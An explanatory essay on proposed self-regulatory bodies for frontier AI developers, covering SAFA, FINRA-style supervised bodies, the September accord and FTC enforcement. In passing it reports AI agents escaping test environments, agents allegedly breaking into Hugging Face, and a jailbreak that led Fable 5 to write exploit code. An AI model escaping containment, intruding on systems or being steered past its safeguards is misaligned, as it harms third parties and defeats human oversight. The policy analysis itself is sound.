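# Self-regulatory bodies for frontier AI developers and their legal standing

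## What a self-regulatory body is and how law can back it

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation through which the firms in an industry set rules for themselves and check that members follow them. Hollywood studios rate their films through one, and American stockbrokers answer to another, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for how they treat customers. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models began to plan such a body, while the White House and Congress argued over how much legal force it needs, if any.

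Frontier developers are firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Proposals differ on which firms qualify. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes starting with any entity that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations (the elementary calculations of a training run) and letting government later replace that number with a test of what a model can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed thresholds based on a firm's finances. The choice of threshold determines which firms pay for compliance and which vote on the rules, so established firms have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

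A self-regulatory body can do four jobs: write rules, inspect members, judge disputed cases and punish breaches. Suppose a rule says that no developer may release a model before testing whether it helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone has to set the test and the pass mark, and someone has to run the test or check the developer's records to confirm that the developer ran it. Someone also has to decide whether a borderline result is a pass when the developer insists it is, and impose a penalty if the developer releases a model that failed. Many bodies write the rules and leave the other three jobs to their members' judgment. The AI proposals are similar. Thomas found rough agreement among those published by July 2026 that a body should set standards for release, but no account of who would check compliance or what would follow a violation.

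The most respectable reason for competitors to regulate themselves is expertise. Developers know things about their own models that outsiders learn late or never. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports complaints from industry insiders that it lacks the skill and money to examine newer models properly. The insiders are hardly neutral, but the government does pay much less than industry. Thomas puts the salary of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A private body can also act faster than an agency, which must normally publish a draft rule and invite comments first.

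Another reason is that competitors share a reputation. When one developer's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into somebody's computers, legislators are likely to blame the whole industry, which hurts the careful firms too.

Another motive for forming such a body is to keep public regulators out, or at least to write the rules before they do. Thomas would use this motive. He argues that a body left alone serves its members best by writing one acceptable set of rules and stopping, so he wants a government agency ready to write the next set if the body does not. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is more suspicious. In remarks reported by TechCentral, he warned that a process confined to the companies solves the companies' problems and lets governments look as though they are acting.

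### Seven levels of legal backing

Legal backing means any way in which law gives force to a private body's rules, and it comes in degrees. Some bodies manage with very little because a gatekeeper helps them. A gatekeeper is a firm outside the regulated group whose cooperation the members need, such as a cinema chain, an insurer or a cloud provider. The supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is near the other end of the scale. It is a private body whose rules are legally binding, and a government agency, the supervisor, approves those rules, hears appeals from the SRO's decisions and can sanction the SRO. FINRA is an SRO supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The last row of the table, direct public regulation, marks the end of the scale and is no longer self-regulation.

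| What stands behind the rules | Familiar example | A firm that refuses a rule | A firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' consent only | The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' safety group | Faces criticism, or expulsion at worst | Loses its seat and little else |
| Contract | The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which many British newspaper publishers have joined by contract | Risks a fine under the contract | Is free once the contract ends |
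| Pressure from gatekeepers | US film ratings | Releases its film unrated, and many cinemas will not show it | Meets the same closed doors |
| Punishment of broken public promises | Company privacy policies, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices | Risks a deception case if it made the promise, and nothing if it did not | Can withdraw the promise for the future |
| Legal reward for joining | Hospital accreditation by the Joint Commission, which Medicare accepts as evidence of adequate standards | Can lose its accreditation | Must pass a government inspection instead to keep Medicare payments |
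| Compulsory membership under a supervisor | FINRA | Faces a fine, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and then the courts | Must stop dealing in securities with the public |
| Direct public regulation | Aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Cannot get or keep its certificate | Must leave the market |

The levels differ most in the right-hand column. A body cannot impose greater losses on its members, in sales or delay, than they would suffer by leaving. Under consent alone, they would lose almost nothing. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it continued to build frontier models. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched on 4 December before executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms, ask even less of developers. They call on developers and deployers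 to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that their backers did not design them to shape a future regulatory system.

The approaches in the middle rows also have weaknesses. Punishing broken promises falls hardest on the firm that promised most precisely, which gives firms a reason to promise vaguely. Rewards work only if the firm wants what the government can offer. Thomas suggests two rewards that the president could offer AI developers without a new statute. One is protection from antitrust law, through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The other is access to federal contracts, which agencies could reserve for developers that follow standards CAISI has approved.

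A body can also combine levels or move between them. Thomas would have Congress forbid cloud hosts and resellers to offer a foreign model until the SRO has certified it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants developers to submit their models for testing voluntarily at first, with the test becoming compulsory for the US market once the method has been shown to work.

### Why a safety limit is harder to keep than a technical standard

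Much of the work of self-regulatory bodies is writing technical standards, which companies often follow without being forced to. A manufacturer whose plugs don't fit standard sockets, for example, loses customers. AI developers have begun to write standards of this kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a common scale that the company was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. All developers benefit from a shared scale and lose no sales by adopting it.

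A safety limit, by contrast, states a condition under which a developer must delay, restrict or stop the training or release of a model. The jailbreak scale would become a safety limit if it also required developers to withdraw any model with a jailbreak above a given score. That requirement would create a problem, because a firm would gain by ignoring it.

Suppose the developers agree in January that nobody will release a model able to break into a bank's network until its safeguards pass a test. This is easy to promise because nobody has such a model. By June one developer does, its safeguards have failed the test, and two rivals expect to release their models within the month. Obeying the limit would now lose that developer customers and revenue, but the limit is meaningless unless the body enforces it anyway. Thomas expects the rivals to insist on enforcement, because members want to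 see one another scrutinised. They may, but each rival also knows that its own model could be the next to fail, which gives it a reason to prefer a lenient precedent.

Developers sometimes stop a release voluntarily. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. But a voluntary decision is weaker evidence than it looks that a company would obey a self-regulatory body's order to stop if it disagreed with the order.

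### From the June restrictions to the November elections

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request. In July Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA. Over the summer AI agents escaped from test environments. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures by the end of September. On 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits (the September accord). Crowell &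 Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page. On 3 November voters gave Democrats both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The June restrictions show how a government acts when it can stop a release but has no procedure for doing so. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government sent a letter ordering the company to block every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern,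 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company could not verify nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

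The affair began when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that all the older and weaker models it tested could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster notice of serious jailbreaks. The export controls ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although no federal framework for approving models existed.

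Most of the technical detail here comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the flaw. Even if the government was right about the danger, the two sides had no agreed test for settling the dispute. OpenAI dealt with a different office, the White House, which asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo, reported by another outlet, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were clearing access "customer by customer". The voluntary review in the executive order had not yet started.

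The episode also gives a rough idea of how a safety limit can hurt a developer commercially. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and during that time OpenAI announced a model that, according to Gold's source, it considered on a par with Mythos. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* notes that both companies had by then filed confidentially for stock-market listings. Investors would therefore be watching any delay. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan for a private body leaves the export-control power in place, and a determined administration could use it again whatever the body had decided.

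### Three positions and where they part

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a developer-run body without government oversight, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Hassabis, Thomas and Bessent favour a private body under government supervision, but differ on who should supervise it and how soon the rules should become binding.

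A third camp wants public authority to come first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA with statutory power to block unsafe models. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate to create its own regulator with "significant penalties", though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to publish a draft law. Others in this camp would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that government licenses or registers to check a developer's safety practices. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who belongs to none of these camps, holds that each company should answer for its own products. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress in early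 December on which ideas could pass.

The camps disagree first about whether private enforcement works without legal backing. Wheeler thinks it doesn't. He says international banking and anti-money-laundering standards worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that without penalties a standard is "only a suggestion". Film ratings, which cinemas enforce without a law requiring it, suggest otherwise, but the comparison holds only if AI has gatekeepers as strong as cinemas.

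Legal backing does not necessarily make a body stricter. A statute can stop members from leaving, but it gives the force of law to weak rules as well as strict ones. The danger is capture, in which the firms that a rule-making body should restrain control it instead. Legal force could make a captured body worse, since newcomers would have to obey rules written by their established rivals.

Antitrust and constitutional law may rule out some designs. An agreement among competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, and when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. The constitutional limit is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars a private body from wielding government power unless a public agency has the final say. Thomas takes it to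 mean that no SRO rule can take effect until the supervising agency approves it.

That approval makes the body subject to politics, including the dispute over who controls it. Because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the SRO's own board for independence and would let only the board dismiss its members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. For AI, he wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each new governor would need majority support from both groups.

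## The case for a body run by the developers alone

The argument for letting AI developers regulate themselves is largely that legislation takes too long. Senators went home before the November elections without advancing a comprehensive AI package, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports, and President Trump opposes federal legislation. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the recommendations a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

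A developer-run body could replace a test as soon as the test stopped being useful. Suppose the body tests whether an AI agent can break out of a closed environment, and one developer's agent escapes by a route the test does not cover. That developer's engineers would know first. If the other members agreed, the body could add the new route to the test within weeks, without the public consultation that slows an agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values this flexibility and warns that rules written before any harm occurs tend to be too prescriptive.

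Supporters also doubt that officials could do the work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, regards safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, ETV Bharat reports. Demis Hassabis's July proposal, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), called for "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests need.

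Common standards could also protect careful companies from being overtaken by less careful competitors. At the end of November Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If every developer had to meet the same standard before training, Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar argument for shared standards.

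Yet all three companies behind SAFA want government involved eventually. Hassabis wants his tests to become compulsory, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has asked Washington for formal standards and a regulatory body. El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Amodei thinks the voluntary measures of late September are not enough and that only law can make every company comply. The companies are therefore arguing for a private body in the meantime. It could develop tests and train auditors for use under a later law, but it could also give Congress an excuse to wait.

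### What SAFA would do

The companies did not originally plan to work without the government. The White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order to create it. Mark Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea and the draft stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it went any further.

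The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later.

SAFA's main functions would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The last could matter most, because a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities leaves open which tests the developer runs, on which version, and how long before release. A standard could settle all three. But nobody has said what SAFA could do to a member that ignored the standard. Of the four jobs of a self-regulatory body, the plan covers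 writing rules and part of inspection, and includes little on judging disputed cases or punishing breaches.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources and want to add more evaluations to those CAISI already runs. In-house testing would give SAFA direct evidence about a model, so it would not have to rely on the developer's account. It would also be expensive, and developers would be paying the people who test their models. If SAFA left testing to others, it would depend on CAISI or on private assessors whose qualifications it had set.

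The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser suggest that the founders want credibility with both political parties and with safety researchers. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list, but the companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the top job. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before advising the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

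SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December. Its founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. OpenAI has confirmed only that it is working with the other two companies on a standards body. The Information reported the name, functions and candidates, citing unnamed people, and Stan notes that her publication had not verified the report. Altman and Brockman were still calling for common safety standards on 30 November, which suggests the companies had not yet agreed on any.

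### How it would differ from the Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a joint safety group. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance on testing and securing frontier models and helps fund outside research. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

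This is useful work, and competitors might not do it without a neutral place to meet. But the Forum cannot fine members or require them to submit models for approval, admit inspectors or postpone releases. The founders intend SAFA to be more forceful and perhaps to take part in testing directly. A separate body would also let them proceed without Meta, whose chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

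A new body could easily have the same weakness as the Forum. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution. SAFA would escape this criticism only if its members gave it powers they have withheld from the Forum. Setting qualifications for auditors would be a modest start, since it would at least make it harder for developers to choose friendly or incompetent auditors.

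### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord after meeting Trump at the White House. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Press accounts such as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, use a different name, but the signatories and the contents match, so this is one document under two names. The Cato Institute sets out its four commitments:

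1. The company adopts "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. It gives an internal team the authority to put those controls into effect.
3. It hires an outside auditor to evaluate the controls and the team's work.
4. It names an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

None of these four is a safety limit or specifies what directors should do about a danger. A developer could discover that its model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, receive a damning audit, show the audit to its board and release the model the next day, apparently without breaking any of them. The accord does make it harder for directors to claim that they did not know about a danger, which may matter in a later lawsuit.

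The accord also does not create a common body. Each auditor reports to the company that hired it, and none of the four commitments lets one signatory inspect another, although Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other," as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

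After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December each company would form its team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for the controls would follow by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, so the first reviews may have little to examine.

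### How a public promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that break promises to their customers. The Cato Institute thinks this makes the accord partly enforceable, because the companies made their commitments in public.

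The FTC set out the elements of a deception case in a 1983 policy statement. The company must have made a claim, left something out or behaved in a way that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim, omission or conduct must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

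If a developer's website claimed that an outside auditor checks its safety controls every year, when it had hired no auditor, the FTC would have a fairly easy case. The claim would be false, and customers would reasonably take it literally. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, and a hospital choosing between two models might well care about this one. The case would be harder if the developer had only signed the accord in Washington and never mentioned it to customers, because the FTC would have to show that the promise had reached them and mattered to them.

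The FTC has already used this power to back a self-regulatory code. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an association of online advertising companies, had a code that required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google said publicly that it belonged to the NAI and followed the code. It also assured users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that track people across websites, but then bypassed those settings and placed the cookies anyway. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of misleading Safari users and, in a separate charge, of misrepresenting its compliance with the NAI code. Google paid $22.5 million to settle and did not admit liability.

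That precedent is limited because Google paid a fine for breaching an existing FTC order. Google had accepted the order in 2011 after a dispute over its social network, Buzz, and the order prohibited it from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. A company without such an order usually pays no fine for a first deception. The FTC instead obtains an order, and the company risks a fine if it breaks that order. The $22.5 million Google paid was at the time the largest penalty the FTC had won for breach of one of its orders, but it equalled only about four hours of Google's revenue that year.

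Vague promises are harder still to enforce. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment, its developer can reply that the controls were robust and failed anyway, and the accord names nobody to decide whether that is true. SAFA could help by defining what a control has to achieve. It could also require its members to declare publicly that they comply, as the NAI does for its own code. A false declaration about a precise standard would give the FTC a much better case, and SAFA could require these declarations without a new statute.

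A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. The law gives some protection to people who relied on the original promise. In 2004, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. But a developer that publicly left the accord and dismissed its auditor a few days later would probably not have deceived anyone.

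A firm that never signed the accord has made no promise that it could break. Companies can also choose which promises to make. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the later Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes a commitment to shut down systems that go wrong, but Google and Meta did not. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry custom and hold everyone to it. This is possible but would be slow. In negligence cases, American courts usually treat custom as evidence of reasonable care and remain free to demand more or less.

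All this depends on the government's willingness to sue. Private citizens cannot bring a case under Section 5, although state attorneys general can bring similar ones under their own consumer laws. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball points out that he left out the FTC. The Cato Institute worries instead that an administration could punish developers as it pleased, because the accord does not limit the government's response. A company with a clean audit could still face export controls.

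### Zuckerberg's alternative: each company answers for itself

Zuckerberg would do without a common body, public or private. Without one, developers could try different safeguards and copy the ones that worked, and a mistake in one company's tests would not become a mistake in everybody's. Established firms would also have no common body from which to exclude newcomers.

Zuckerberg nevertheless signed the September accord, and described it as "a start". All four of its commitments concern how a company supervises itself, so the accord is closer to his position than to SAFA.

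His approach relies heavily on customers and courts. Customers can punish a developer whose model harms them, but they may not care about harm to strangers, and an escaped agent can attack a business that never bought the model. Courts are supposed to handle such cases. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer-fraud law when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case may show whether a developer has to pay for what its agents do on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply.

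Lawsuits also come after the damage. They may work well for a hacked company that can count its losses and recover them, but a developer could not compensate for the deaths in an epidemic that its model helped someone start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues for strong liability together with regulation, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' race. That seems better than relying on liability alone.

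### Who has a voice in the rules

Rival developers have a different complaint about SAFA. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules. What he disputes, in a blog post that The Straits Times quotes, is who should draft them, which companies should take part and whom they will benefit. (He also accuses the large American developers of forming a "cartel", which is a matter for antitrust law.)

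SAFA's reported plans give him some reason for concern. The body would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards as their models improved. By then the three founders might have written rules that suited their own way of doing business. For example, a company that runs its model on its own servers could meet a requirement to monitor every user, but the developer of an open model could not, because it does not know who is using the model.

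The founders can reasonably reply that a body that rests on consent cannot bind anyone who stays out, and that the companies with the most capable models are most likely to know which tests are worth running. The founders could also admit others later, since they have not settled the terms of membership. Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently does not object to common commitments as such.

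But this reply weakens as SAFA becomes more successful. If insurers or government buyers began to ask for its certificate, staying out would become expensive, and smaller firms would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Seats for rivals would meet much of Gomez's complaint but would do less for the people a dangerous model might harm, most of whom do not work for any AI developer. Rice or Prabhakar might speak for them, but the three companies would still choose who got the job.

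## The case for a private body under government supervision

Supporters of a supervised SRO want the developers' engineers to help write the rules, but they also want the rules to be binding. Unlike SAFA's members, members of a supervised SRO could not leave when a rule became burdensome, and the supervisor could reject any rule that favored them too much.

The main argument is that a careful developer falls behind unless its competitors have to follow the same rules. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a promise about the safety of its new models because it saw little sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A statute could bind competitors that stayed out of a developer-run body, which the body could not do itself.

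A supervised body could still act quickly. Thomas would copy FINRA's two-speed process for changing rules. A major new rule would go through public comment and agency review, with a legal deadline of months. A minor change, such as a harder version of an existing test, could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend it afterwards. Industry fees would pay for engineers the government cannot afford.

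Thomas also thinks this is the only kind of regulation that could pass. Companies want Congress to override state AI laws, and safety advocates want rules that somebody enforces. Each side can block the other's bill, but a supervised SRO offers something to both.

### Four versions of the plan

Thomas's plan is the most detailed and the strictest. In April he proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into an SRO under a new federal agency. His July version has a different supervisor, but both versions make membership compulsory and the rules binding from the start.

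Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The FARO would begin by checking developers' procedures, because there are no agreed standards yet for the models themselves. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out which risks it watches for, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Audits of the models would begin once the FARO had adopted standards for them. Until then, a developer could pass its audits by following a lax framework.

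Google is also vague about what would be mandatory. The paper's examples include FINRA and other bodies with binding rules, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The two descriptions may refer to different stages, but the paper gives no date for moving from one to the other.

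Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, sets out a plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that begins with testing models. The body would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that touch on national security. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them.

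Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger requirement. Testing would become compulsory for the US market once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis does not say who would decide this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.

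Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Google's paper has no such provision.

The Treasury-backed plan is the least well known because the government has not published it. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg report, the regulator that Scott Bessent helped to plan would report to the SEC. Financial firms, which fear AI-assisted attacks on banks, would set safety standards with the AI companies, which would at least give some potential victims a say. But in July it was still unclear what the body would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

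### Who can overrule whom

Thomas's July article describes how the SRO would make rules under the supervisor's authority. Suppose several AI agents have escaped from their developers' internal systems, and the supervisor wants a rule on testing agents that only the developer's staff will use. It asks the SRO to propose one by a deadline set in law. The SRO's technical staff draft the rule, and its board votes on it. The supervisor then approves the rule or sends it back. If the SRO misses the deadline or proposes an inadequate rule, the supervisor can put its own into force. The SRO can also propose rules without being asked, but they need the same approval.

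Thomas's proposal combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular matter but, according to Thomas, can do little if the proposal is poor. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers, but would limit its edits to the subjects that Congress had assigned to the SRO. The supervisor would have to give reasons for its rules, and the courts could review disputes.

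Suppose the rule is in force and the SRO's examiners believe a developer skipped some of the tests. If the developer disagrees, the two sides first try to settle on a remedy. If they fail, the SRO holds a formal hearing. The developer can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. If the SRO ignores the violation, the supervisor can act against the developer directly and sanction the SRO.

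Three rounds of appeal could take longer than a model stays on the market. Thomas does not say whether a developer could keep selling a disputed model during the appeals. The Cato Institute wants Congress to decide this in advance and set deadlines for the agency's review.

Thomas's two articles are also in some tension. In April he wrote that minor changes could take effect before the agency had reviewed them, but in July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules because the Constitution requires it. These positions are consistent only if making a test harder does not count as a new rule. If it does, the SRO loses much of its advantage in speed, since it would need to change tests more often than anything else.

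### Which agency should supervise

Thomas would have the supervisor vet the board, approve the budget, decide which developers must join and write the rules for open models, as well as approve the body's rules and hear appeals. Most of this is ordinary regulatory work, except judging whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model. Some of the test results would also be secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would soon produce such information, which foreign spies would want.

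The table compares the main candidates, largely on Thomas's assessment.

| Supervisor | Approving rules, hearing appeals and disciplining the SRO | Judging tests for dangerous capabilities | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Has supervised SROs since 1934 | Lacks the specialists and the security clearances | Would depend on other agencies for technical advice |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI | CAISI has little experience, and its parent agency sets standards but does not regulate | CAISI already tests frontier models, though industry insiders doubt its resources | The department usually promotes industry's interests |
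| Energy Department | Lacks a regulatory culture | Could draw on national laboratories that do classified work | Would tend to treat AI questions as energy questions |
| New agency | Congress could design it for the job | Would have to recruit specialists or take them from CAISI | Hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to set up |

Thomas wanted a new agency in April but had settled on the Commerce Department by July. He no longer sees formal independence as an advantage, because the president can dismiss an agency's head. He would split CAISI in two. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form the new supervisor, still within the department. The rest would stay at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google's paper suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy.

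CAISI is a shaky foundation, however. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A supervisor that rejects people for having worked at a frontier developer will struggle to find anyone who understands frontier models. Commerce also imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, so the company might not see the department as a neutral judge of its appeals.

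The Cato Institute proposes several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing. This arrangement makes good use of existing expertise and would suit a model built for one purpose. But a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies, and no existing agency specialises in AI agents that escape human control.

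### What the president could do without Congress

Some of this could begin without a new law, through the two rewards Thomas suggests, antitrust protection and access to federal contracts. Developers that accepted them would set up an early version of the SRO, which would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Developers would have reason to join early because the first guidelines would probably shape any later law.

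The government buys a lot of software, but a developer that earns most of its money from consumers could give up federal contracts and carry on. The president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but without a statute cannot use one to make a private company join an SRO or pay its fines. Naming the SEC as supervisor would not solve this, because its power over SROs comes from securities statutes, which cover exchanges, brokers and the like, and the president cannot extend that power to AI safety by order. Compulsory membership and binding rules both need an act of Congress.

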